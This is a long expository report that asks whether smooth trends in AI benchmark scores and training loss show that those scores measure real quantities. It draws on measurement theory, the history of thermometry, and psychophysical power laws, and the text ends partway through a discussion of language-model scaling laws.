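# Regular trends as evidence that AI capability scores measure real quantities

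## What a regular trend could show about a measure

Researchers judge what AI systems can do mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The scores often follow simple curves. As developers use more computation to train a language model, its average error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a power law, a relation of the form y = kx^a. Accuracy on many benchmarks rises along an S-shaped curve. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, has risen steadily. In this report, a regularity is a simple relation of this kind that holds over a wide range. Regularities are useful for forecasting. Many people also take them as a sign that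 the scores measure something real, as a thermometer measures temperature, but that inference needs an argument.

Suppose a new version of a model comes out each year, and three successive versions get 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the questions on a test wrong.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | 1/error | log2(1/error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 8 | 3 |

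Accuracy gained 25 points and then 12.5, so its growth is slowing. The reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of questions per mistake, is growing exponentially. Its logarithm, which counts how many times the error rate has halved, rises in a straight line. Yet the columns contain the same information, since each can be computed from any other. If the pattern holds for a fourth year, they all imply an error rate of 6.25%. They differ only in whether progress appears slowing, steady or exponential, and further testing of the model could not settle that, because nobody disagrees about which questions it got wrong.

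Replacing each score with the date on which a model first reached it turns any series that only goes up into a straight line, because the new scores rise by exactly one year per year.

### Which statements survive a relabelling

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order of things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabelling works as long as the harder mineral keeps the higher number. Such a relabelling, which preserves order but may change the distances between numbers, is called a monotone transformation.

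On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the only permissible changes to the numbers have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only permissible change is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches, and "twice as much" has a meaning.

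| Statement about a trend | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer model scores higher than the older | survives | survives | survives |
| Scores have risen every year | survives | survives | survives |
| Scores rise in a straight line | fails | survives | survives |
| The rise is accelerating | fails | survives | survives |
| Scores double every year | fails | fails | survives |

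So almost all claims about the *shape* of a trend require at least an interval scale. Stevens's quick check is to square or cube all the values. If the scale still works just as well, it is not an interval scale.

A benchmark score that counts wrong answers is on a ratio scale, so a model with ten mistakes has made exactly twice as many as a model with five. But most people care about the ability behind the mistakes, and the same count may be only an ordinal measure of that ability. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal. He tolerated averaging them because it often led to fruitful results, but warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

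Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the mathematical tools of reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis need variables of a known scale type, and that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory. If an engineer puts an ordinal score into a formula that adds and multiplies, the result will depend on the numbers chosen to label the ranks.

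### The argument from lawfulness

People who cite a smooth curve as evidence may be making either of two arguments. The weaker one is good. A stable relation would be very unlikely if the score were just noise. If ten models were scored at random, their scores would fall in exact order of training computation about once in 3.6 million tries, so finding ten models in that order all but rules out pure chance.

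A regular trend easily rules out noise, but it doesn't show which quantity the score measures. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both rise smoothly with age, so the two would correlate well across a school. A smooth curve of shoe size against age shows that the shoe-measuring device works, but it gives no support to the idea that shoe size measures vocabulary. Similarly, an orderly benchmark score must reflect something that changes in an orderly way, which could be mathematical ability or familiarity with the test's format.

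The strong argument is that a simple law, such as a straight line or a clean exponential, shows that the score is a quantity with meaningful intervals. This is a reasonable idea, because if a scale badly distorted the underlying attribute, we would expect laws written in it to look irregular, and a simple law would be a strange coincidence. Some physicists and philosophers have even recommended choosing whichever scale makes the laws simplest.

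A researcher who is free to choose the scale can always make a single rising curve straight. The argument is therefore strong only when the same scale has to work for many curves at once. A scale that straightens the progress of one family of models may bend that of another, and if it straightens them all, something other than the researcher's choice is responsible. In one well-documented case from physics, scientists did get from orderly readings to a real quantity, but they needed much more than a smooth curve.

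### How thermometers earned their scale

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how eighteenth-century thermometers gave orderly readings that disagreed with one another. NYU's lecture notes on the book reproduce a comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury stood at 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol stood at 22, 44 and 70, and the water at 5, 26 and 57. A bath that starts at 0 and warms by 25 degrees an hour on the mercury scale would warm by 5 degrees in the first hour on the water scale, then by 21, 31 and 43. The heating is steady on the mercury scale but accelerates on the water scale, even though both scales put these temperatures in the same order.

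It was hard to decide which instrument was right because of what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. An experimenter wants to know a quantity X, the temperature, but can see only Y, the height of a column of liquid. Inferring X from Y requires a law connecting them, X = f(Y), but to test that law the experimenter would have to know X already.

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to get around this problem in 1772 by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must come to a temperature exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on the 80-degree scale he used. In such a mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat at every point on the scale. John Dalton rejected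 that assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed, while the French scientist René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, thought they were cooler.

In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that all gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount. This regularity made gases attractive as thermometers, but it didn't show that equal increases in volume mark equal increases in temperature. As Chang points out, even if the volume of a gas depends only on temperature, it need not be a *linear* function of temperature. The same point applies to every smooth curve of AI scores.

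In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that ought not to matter. This was easier than finding out which thermometer gave the true temperature, and it let him make progress. Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the type of glass. When the air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354° and one made of a kind of crystal read 360.5°. Air thermometers did better. Regnault filled two of them to quite different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3° of each other all the way to 340°.

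Regnault's test needs hardly any theory of heat. It relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two different values in the same situation. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes this sort of agreement as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. That seems right, and the condition is only minimal because two types of thermometer could each agree with their own kind and still disagree with one another. A thermometer that Regnault filled with a different gas drifted almost 3° away from the air thermometer near 320°. According to the NYU notes on a later chapter of Chang's book, Regnault also did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature. His comparisons stopped far short of the temperature of a potter's kiln.

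Temperature intervals became meaningful as scientists slowly connected theory to instruments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy, and then worked with Joule to connect the definition to actual gas thermometers. Independent instruments also began to agree. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and got about −40 °C from all of them, though none was beyond doubt. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from standards they know to be imperfect and use them to build the knowledge that corrects those standards.

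An AI researcher could copy Regnault's part of this fairly directly by writing a second set of questions to the same specification, or running the same questions through different testing software, and checking whether the gaps between models stay the same size. If the gaps change, there is little point in arguing about whether the curve is linear.

### Quantity as a hypothesis

Temperature turned out to have the quantitative structure that its users had assumed. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has spent much of his career objecting to people who take such structure for granted for other attributes. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates how much of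 it there is. The scientific task comes first because the claim that an attribute is quantitative is an empirical hypothesis and may be false. He argues that psychologists went straight to the instrumental task without doing the scientific one.

Michell uses "quantitative structure" to mean, roughly, that amounts of the attribute add up. Any two different amounts differ by a third amount, and amounts combine as numbers do, whatever the order. For length, we can check some of this by laying rods end to end. Temperatures can't be combined that way, and Michell accepts that the evidence for temperature and density is indirect. He objects to having no evidence at all, direct or indirect.

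He gives an example of a test that could fail. Suppose a listener judges that the step in loudness from tone A to tone B equals the step from D to E, and that the step from B to C equals the step from E to F. If differences in loudness are quantities, the listener must also judge the whole step from A to C equal to the step from D to F. This is guaranteed for distances on a ruler, but only an experiment can show whether it holds for sensations.

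More general tests became available in 1964, when R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which shows how to derive intervals from order alone. Take nine models, one for each combination of three model sizes and three amounts of training data, and suppose a benchmark can only rank them. If size and data each make a separate contribution to ability and the contributions add, then certain rankings are impossible. Say the small model with a medium amount of data beats the medium model with little data, and the medium model with a lot of data beats the large model with a medium amount. Then the small model with a lot of data must beat the large model with little. This prediction depends only on order, so if it fails, no monotone transformation of the scores can make it hold. If a whole family of such conditions held over a fine enough grid, there would be experimental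 support for an interval scale on which the contributions add, fixed except for its unit and zero point.

A fitted mathematical model can pass serious tests even if none of them checks whether the attribute it describes is a quantity. Charles Spearman, who founded the statistical study of intelligence, proposed in 1904 that performance on each intellectual task comes from a general ability and a specific one. He tested predictions about the pattern of correlations between tests. Those predictions concerned how many abilities were at work, and Michell notes that they did not depend on whether the abilities were quantities.

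He is equally unpersuaded by criterion evidence, the support a measure gets from correlating with some outside variable. If a test predicts who will succeed in a training course, that discovery "raises a scientific issue, it does not solve one". The issue is why the test predicts success, and a quantitative ability that causes both the scores and the success is one of a great many possible answers.

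How much this objection matters for a chart of AI scores depends on the claim being made. A forecast that next year's model will get 6.25% of the questions wrong is about a count, so we can test it by counting wrong answers, without a theory of quantity. The objection applies to claims such as "capability has doubled" or "progress is twice as fast as in 2023", when the speaker means ability itself. Those claims require ability to have an interval or ratio structure, and a trend that fits the scores well doesn't show that it has one.

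### Trust from a network of laws

The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced the idea of construct validity in 1955, set a less demanding standard. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations, and that a measure can be trusted when many of the network's predictions about it hold.

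In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that nomological networks ("nomological" means "of laws") are the best available framework for language models. The main alternative he considers is Denny Borsboom's view that a measure is valid only if the attribute it measures really exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would even mean for a language model to possess such an attribute. Borsboom, in turn, objects that hardly any term in psychology has a network rich enough to fix its meaning. The reply is that psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs, whereas the same language model can be run on another benchmark very cheaply.

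That reply is only partly convincing. Easy testing produces many correlations, but the network must also specify in advance which should be high and which low. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, should correlate. But if each correlates just as well with a quiz on geography or history, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, and more correlations of the same size would not provide any. The scores might reflect only a general knack for benchmarks.

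Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that although the term "construct validity" is widely used, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Even a completely successful network would not solve Michell's problem. If two benchmarks rank models in the same order, they will still do so after any order-preserving transformation of either set of scores, so their agreement is evidence about what the scores reflect but little evidence about the intervals between them.

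### Four questions for any regular trend

These precedents suggest four questions to put to each regularity in AI scores.

1. Could the regularity have failed? Regnault's air thermometers might have disagreed by several degrees, as the mercury ones did. A chart of the best score achieved so far, by contrast, can never go down, whatever the models do.

2. Does its form survive a change of scale? Sometimes the scale has a claim of its own, because the score is a count or a number of minutes. Then "doubling" is a fact about counts or minutes, and it takes a further argument to make it a fact about ability. If there is no such claim, only the order of the models is safe.

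3. Does it predict new cases? With enough adjustable parameters a curve will pass close to any set of points, so the test is how it does on models and tasks that played no part in the fitting. Success within the old range is also no guarantee beyond it.

4. Would selection, a common cause or optimisation produce it anyway? Test-makers may keep the tests that give orderly results and drop the rest. Growing budgets may push up every score at once, as age does with shoes and vocabulary. Developers may train their models for the very test on the chart. In all of these cases the score is far from noise, and the curve can be perfectly smooth.

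## Stevens' power law of sensation

Psychophysics studies how sensations depend on the physical stimuli that cause them. An instrument can measure the pressure of a sound wave, but not how loud the sound seems to a listener, so a law of loudness requires a way to turn listeners' judgments into numbers. In the 1950s Stevens, who had published his classification of scales a decade earlier, believed he had found both the method and the law. The law fits much data, but psychologists still disagree about what the fit shows.

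### From Fechner's logarithm to Stevens's power

Gustav Fechner founded the field in 1860, building on experiments by Ernst Heinrich Weber. Weber had found that the smallest noticeable increase in a weight is a roughly constant fraction of that weight. If the fraction is 5%, a person who can just tell 105 g from 100 g will need 210 g to notice a change from 200 g. Fechner then assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. It takes about 14 steps of 5% to get from 100 g to 200 g, and about 14 more to get from 200 g to 400 g, so each doubling of the weight adds the same amount of heaviness. Sensation therefore grows as the logarithm of the stimulus:

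s = a log I

Here I is the intensity as a multiple of the weakest detectable stimulus, and a is a constant for each sense. Fechner ran no experiments on how heavy the weights felt. He derived the logarithm from Weber's fraction and his assumption that all just-noticeable steps feel equal. Critics have mostly attacked that assumption. Stevens was so dismissive of the theory that, according to Dzhafarov and Colonius, many later psychophysicists valued Fechner mainly for his methods of measuring thresholds.

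Stevens thought it was possible to ask people directly. In his method of magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a reference light, say, and calls its brightness 10. A participant who finds the next light twice as bright should answer 20, and one who finds it half as bright should answer 5. In the reverse task, magnitude production, the experimenter names the ratio and the participant adjusts the stimulus until it seems, for instance, three times as loud as the reference. Stevens usually averaged the answers of several observers and fitted a curve of the form

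ψ = kI^a

where ψ is the strength of the sensation, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the sense. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log ψ = log k + a log I, which is a straight line with slope a on logarithmic axes. Stevens summed up the law as a principle about ratios, that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. Under Fechner's law, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal *differences* between sensations.

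| Sensation | Physical stimulus | Exponent a | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Patch of light seen in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times as bright |
| Loudness | Sound pressure of a 3,000 Hz tone | 0.67 | 1.6 times as loud |
| Length | Projected line | 1 | Twice as long |
| Redness | Saturation of a red–gray mixture | 1.7 | 3.2 times as red |
| Electric shock | Current through the fingers | 3.5 | 11 times as strong |

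Sensation grows more slowly than the stimulus when the exponent is below 1, and faster when it is above 1. If participants can report ratios of sensation, the numbers they give lie on a ratio scale. But the curve alone doesn't establish that they can, because it only relates physical intensity to the reported numbers. Stevens had to assume that those numbers were proportional to the sensations.

### Matching one sense to another

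His best evidence for that assumption came from an experiment in which participants give no numbers at all. In cross-modality matching, a participant adjusts a light until it seems as bright as a given tone is loud. If both senses follow power laws, the two sensations are equal when

k₁I₁^a₁ = k₂I₂^a₂

and solving for the second stimulus gives I₂ = cI₁^(a₁/a₂), where c is a constant. The matches should therefore follow a power law too, and its exponent should be the ratio of the two exponents that came from magnitude estimation. With the values in the table, the exponent for matching light to sound should be about 0.67/0.33, or 2. When the experimenter doubles the sound pressure, the participant should make the light four times as intense.

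This prediction is risky because fitting the two original curves doesn't guarantee it. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, note that researchers have run relatively few direct tests, but that those tests found the predicted exponent. The pairs tested included loudness with line length, brightness with loudness, and pain with handgrip force. In 1960 Stevens and two colleagues used grip force to measure the growth of seven sensations. Other experimenters checked that matches are transitive, meaning that if a light matches a tone and the tone matches a third stimulus, the light also matches the third.

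Magnitude estimates predict how people adjust a light with a dial. Anyone who thinks the estimates reflect only people's habits with numbers has to explain this, and there is a fairly simple explanation that doesn't require Stevens's law.

### The same matches from Fechner's law

Suppose Fechner was right about both senses, so that

s₁ = a₁ log I₁ and s₂ = a₂ log I₂

A participant who makes the two sensations equal sets a₁ log I₁ = a₂ log I₂. Dividing by a₂ gives log I₂ = (a₁/a₂) log I₁, and therefore

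I₂ = I₁^(a₁/a₂)

This is a power law, although neither sensation follows one. Two logarithmic senses and two power-law senses both produce a straight matching line on logarithmic axes, so the line's shape is not evidence for either law over the other.

The derivation so far explains the form of the matches, but not how Stevens could predict the actual exponent from people's numbers. It can explain this too if we treat numbers as one more thing that people match to sensations. Suppose the felt size of a number N is also logarithmic, n = b log N. A participant who picks a number that feels as large as the tone is loud sets b log N = a₁ log I₁, so the answers follow N = I₁^(a₁/b). When the same person judges lights, the answers follow N = I₂^(a₂/b). Stevens would record the exponents a₁/b and a₂/b, and their ratio, a₁/a₂, is the exponent that appears when the person matches light to sound. D.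 M. MacKay published a derivation of the power law from logarithmic sensation in 1963.

This works because a match shows only that two sensations are equal. Equal sensations stay equal if we replace every sensation ψ by its logarithm, its square, or any other increasing function of it. Taking the logarithm of Stevens's law, kI^a, gives log k + a log I, which has the form of Fechner's law. Matching therefore can't distinguish the two laws, however precise the matches are.

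If loudness were logarithmic and brightness followed a power law, and no single relabelling of both scales gave them the same form, matches between them would curve on logarithmic axes. The experiments that found straight lines therefore support the claim that the senses share one form, and that the *ratio* between two exponents is a fact about the people tested. They leave open whether the shared form is a power law, a logarithm or something else.

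### What people do with numbers

To choose between the forms, a researcher needs to know how people's answers relate to their sensations, and can investigate this by changing how people answer. In category rating, participants sort stimuli into a fixed set of classes, such as 1 for the faintest to 7 for the loudest, and are supposed to keep the classes equally spaced. If category ratings and magnitude estimates both measured sensation accurately, their curves would differ only in unit and zero point.

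Krueger (1989) reports in *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens* that power functions can fit both magnitude estimates and category ratings, but that the exponent for magnitude estimates is typically about twice the exponent for category ratings. If the exponents were 0.5 and 0.25, for example, a sixteenfold increase in stimulus intensity would multiply the magnitude estimate by four and the category rating by two.

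| Physical intensity | Magnitude estimate | Category scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 256 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The second step is four times as large as the first according to the magnitude estimates, twice as large according to the category scale, and the same size on the logarithmic scale.

Stevens thought the category ratings were biased. That could be right, since people with only seven labels may spread them over whatever stimuli they happen to get. The opposite explanation is that people use numbers too expansively when they estimate magnitudes. If the sensation is s = I^a and people answer with a power of the sensation, N = s^b, then

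N = (I^a)^b = I^(ab)

The experimenter observes only the product ab. An observed exponent of 0.6 could come from a sensation with exponent 0.6 and people who report numbers proportional to it (b = 1), or from a sensation with exponent 0.3 and people who square it (b = 2). Cross-modality matching again doesn't help, because the same b multiplies both exponents and cancels in their ratio.

Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, looked for a particular cause of distortion. They suspected that people think more about the distances between numbers than about their ratios, and so hold back from the large numbers that bright lights require. When the reference is 10, participants have only the numbers between 0 and 10 for darker lights, but every number above 10 for brighter ones. A light ten times as bright as the reference should get 100, which is 90 away,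 while a light one-tenth as bright should get 1, which is only 9 away.

In the first study, 20 participants judged gray rectangles in the usual way and also on a reversed scale where small numbers meant bright. On the reversed scale, they gave more extreme ratings to bright stimuli and less extreme ratings to dark ones. In a second study, 34 participants first said whether a rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference, and then how much, always using numbers above 10. With this procedure, brightness was a roughly linear function of luminance, whereas Stevens had found an exponent of about a third. The results are good evidence that the strongly curved function depends partly on the response scale, but only weak evidence that brightness really is linear, because the new procedure may have biases of its own.

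### Exponents that change with the experiment

If each sense had its own exponent, different laboratories should find about the same value for it. Mertens and colleagues cite exponents from 0.24 to 0.85 for loudness. A tenfold increase in the stimulus makes the sensation 1.7 times as strong with the lowest exponent and 7 times as strong with the highest.

Part of the variation comes from the stimuli that experimenters choose. Trygg Engen was the first to report that a wider range of intensities goes with a smaller exponent, and E. C. Poulton, reviewing the literature, found that stimulus range could explain 30% of the variance in exponents. This could happen if participants use numbers from about 1 to 100 whatever they are judging. The exponent would then be 1 when the strongest stimulus is 100 times the weakest, and 0.5 when it is 10,000 times the weakest, even if the participants' senses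 had not changed. Exponents also tend to be larger when the experimenter puts the reference in the middle of the range than when it is near one end.

Robert Teghtsoonian interpreted the connection with range more favourably in 1971. He proposed that the ratio between the strongest and weakest sensations is about the same in every sense, so a sense that handles a very wide range of physical intensities, as vision does, must have a small exponent. On this view the exponents measure something real, the range each sense covers. Poulton's 30% also leaves most of the variance unexplained, and some of it could reflect real differences between the senses.

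Range effects also don't come only from how people use numbers. Lawrence Marks had found that changing the range of intensities at two sound frequencies changed which tones people judged equally loud, and he attributed this to bias in their answers. Schneider and Parker reproduced the effect by asking listeners only which of two pairs of tones had the larger difference in loudness. Since the listeners gave no numbers, the range may have changed the loudness itself. If so, people's use of numbers would explain less of the effect, but a tone of a given intensity would have no single loudness for a law to describe.

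Another difficulty is that the smooth curve often comes from data pooled across people. *What are we estimating* (2016) notes that power laws seem to fit pooled data better than individual data, and Mertens and colleagues list studies in which the law fitted the average but not the individuals. Averaging individual curves that bend in different ways can produce a straighter curve. But other studies, including some by Marks and by Stevens's collaborators, found good fits for individuals as well.

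Some experimenters have also built the law into their procedure. In *A power law study of the edge influence on the perceived filling-in*, participants practised by judging the lengths of seven lines. They moved on to the main experiment, on brightness, only after a power function with an exponent near 1 closely fitted their judgments, which took each of them two to four training sessions. This is a sensible way to check that people understand the task, but their line judgments can't count as new evidence that perceived length has an exponent of 1.

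### Doubling and then tripling

For about forty years, nobody had a direct test of whether people who say "twice" and "three times" are reporting ratios of sensation. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out which assumptions Stevens's method needs and turned two of them into testable conditions.

The first condition is commutativity. A listener who doubles the loudness of a tone and then triples it should end at the same sound level as when she triples it first and then doubles it. This could easily fail, because someone who doubled by adding 10 decibels and tripled by raising the decibel figure by 30% would go from 40 to 50 to 65 decibels in one order, and from 40 to 52 to 62 in the other. The second condition is multiplicativity. Doubling and then tripling should end at the same level as making the tone six times as loud in one step.

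Narens's theory represents an adjustment by the equation

φ(x) = f(p) · φ(t)

where t is the starting tone, x is the tone the listener produces, φ is the internal scale of loudness, and p is the number word in the instruction. The function f gives the ratio that the listener actually produces on hearing that word. If commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions, an equation of this kind is possible and the listener is working with a ratio scale. Taking the number words literally requires f(p) = p as well, and so requires multiplicativity. Narens (2006) calls the literal version the strong form of Stevens's assumption. In the weak form, people do produce ratios, but the ratio they produce for "three times" may not be 3.

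Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on ten listeners, themselves included. The listeners heard half-second tones through headphones and adjusted them to be two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a standard. They also tripled the loudness of tones they had earlier doubled, and doubled the loudness of tones they had earlier tripled. Most started from both 40 and 55 decibels, and each made every type of adjustment 15 times. One typical listener, starting from 40 decibels, reached 86.5 decibels by doubling and then tripling, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling. When asked to make the tone six times as loud in a single adjustment, she set it to 81.9 decibels.

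The other results were similar. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, and multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. On average, the two-step adjustments overshot the direct one by about 5 decibels, or roughly five just-noticeable differences. They ended above the level listeners chose for *seven* times as loud. To check whether two adjustments simply accumulate more error than one, Ellermeier and Faulhammer had two listeners first match the standard and then make the match six times as loud, but the gap remained.

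So the listeners behaved as if they had a ratio scale of loudness, but we can't read its values off the numbers they used. The result also rules out the simplest account of how people distort numbers, in which each number stands for itself raised to a constant power b. If "six" stood for 6^b, and "two" and "three" for 2^b and 3^b, multiplicativity would hold for any b, because 2^b × 3^b = 6^b. It failed, so dividing a magnitude exponent by a constant b won't recover the true one.

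Ellermeier and Faulhammer's averaged data followed power functions well, even though the literal interpretation of those functions failed in the same experiment. The exponent was 0.76 for adjustments that started from 40 decibels and 1.35 for those that started from 55, a difference large enough to count against a single power law for loudness.

Later tests mostly gave the same pattern. In *Examining the validity of numerical ratios in loudness fractionation* (Zimmer, 2005), listeners produced fractions of a loudness instead of multiples, and again commutativity typically held while multiplicativity failed. In a parallel experiment on brightness by Matthias Peißner, commutativity held for 8 of 11 participants, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 he tested for it. Researchers have since found similar results for circle size, tone duration and the pitch intervals between notes.

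Ellermeier and colleagues then applied the test to cross-modality matching. Their 20 participants followed instructions such as making a sound three times as intense as a light was bright, and then made a light some multiple of that sound. Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests, where chance alone would produce about 4, and multiplicativity failed in 17. The direct sixfold adjustment tended to come out too high, whereas with loudness alone it had come out too low, so people don't use the word "six" the same way in every task.

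A follow-up found weaker support for a common scale. In *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, Ellermeier and Kattner (2026) tested 13 people both within one sense and across two. Commutativity failed in 2 of 26 tests within a sense but in 9 of 26 across senses. Adjustments made across senses also tended to end at different levels from those made within one. When participants tripled and then doubled a sound by way of a light, they finished almost 6 decibels lower on average than when they used sounds throughout. Ellermeier and Kattner suggest that people have one internal scale but use different reference points in different tasks. This may be true, but the reference points can't be observed, and adding such parameters makes it easier to reconcile the theory with a failed test.

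Commutativity also doesn't establish that people judge ratios. Adding 2 and then 3 gives the same total as adding 3 and then 2, so people who judged differences between sensations could pass the test too. In 1961 Warren Torgerson suggested that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the instructions. The ratio of 2 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 6 to 4, but the difference is smaller, so in principle a person who could judge both would rank the two pairs one way by ratio and the opposite way by difference. For most kinds of sensation, people seem to give the same ranking whichever they are asked for. Narens can account for this within his theory, in which both kinds of judgment can use one internal ratio scale. But if people have only one relation to report, calling it a ratio leads to Stevens's law and calling it a difference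 leads to Fechner's.

### The case for Stevens

Stevens's defenders have some evidence that doesn't depend on what "twice as loud" means to a listener. In 1933 Harvey Fletcher and Wilden Munson studied how loudness adds up. If a tone in both ears is twice as loud as the same tone in one ear, listeners can adjust a one-ear tone to match the two-ear tone, and the adjustment shows how much stronger a tone must be to double its loudness. Measured this way, loudness grows as about the cube root of sound intensity. Intensity is proportional to the square of sound pressure, so this corresponds to an exponent of 0.67 for pressure, the same as in the table of Stevens's exponents. Early experiments in which people directly adjusted tones to half the loudness agreed well with this result.

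This agreement is better evidence than another smooth curve would be, because an arbitrary relabelling of the scale would not preserve additivity. If the loudnesses in the two ears add on one scale, their logarithms do not. The weak point is the assumption that loudness adds. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993) tested combinations of two tones of different pitch and found systematic departures from additivity, which they attributed to the lower tone partly masking the higher one. Because those tones interfere with each other, the result limits the argument but does not refute it for two ears.

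Zwislocki and Goodman (1980) argued in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes* that people attach numbers to sensations in an absolute way. Their experiments with line lengths indicated that numbers acquire a subjective size before the age of six and keep it afterwards. Such stable habits would explain why magnitude estimates are as repeatable as they are. But stable habits can also distort the estimates consistently, and the failures of multiplicativity suggest that they often do.

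The relations between exponents have replicated more consistently than their absolute values. *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* describes an experiment in which researchers trained observers to judge 1,000 Hz tones on a fixed scale with an exponent of 0.6. The observers then judged 65 Hz tones without feedback. All of them produced a larger exponent for the low tones, and the ratio between the two exponents, about 0.7, varied very little from person to person. Two other studies of similar frequencies found ratios of 0.64 and 0.69. Training had fixed how the observers used numbers, so the remaining difference between the exponents was a repeatable fact about hearing. Stevens stressed that the law is useful for predicting how loud people will find a complex noise from measurements of its spectrum. Predictable reports may be enough for that purpose.

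The most careful attempt to rescue the power law doesn't take people's numbers at face value. R. Duncan Luce, one of the inventors of conjoint measurement, developed a theory in which one function describes sensation and another describes how people distort numbers. Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) tested parts of it by asking listeners to compare the loudness of two pairs of intensities, each pair having one intensity for each ear. Luce also derived a condition on behaviour that, if the two functions can be separated, holds exactly when the sensation function is a power function. When he and Ragnar Steingrimsson tested this condition, just over half of the listeners satisfied it, and a power function was a reasonable approximation for the rest.

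## The power law of training loss and its link to task scores

Stevens had to trust the numbers people chose, but a computer calculates a language model's loss from the model's predictions. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, in units called nats. During training, the developers' software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss.

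Loss is on a ratio scale, like a count of wrong answers. A model would reach zero loss only by predicting every token correctly and with certainty.

### Laws from controlled training runs

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only the number of parameters N held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

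L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss followed a similar law for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095. The trends held over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in training compute. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that covers limited size and limited data together:

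L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss.

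Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens of text. The runs varied model size and training length but kept the type of model and the source of text the same. The team wanted to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text with the same compute.

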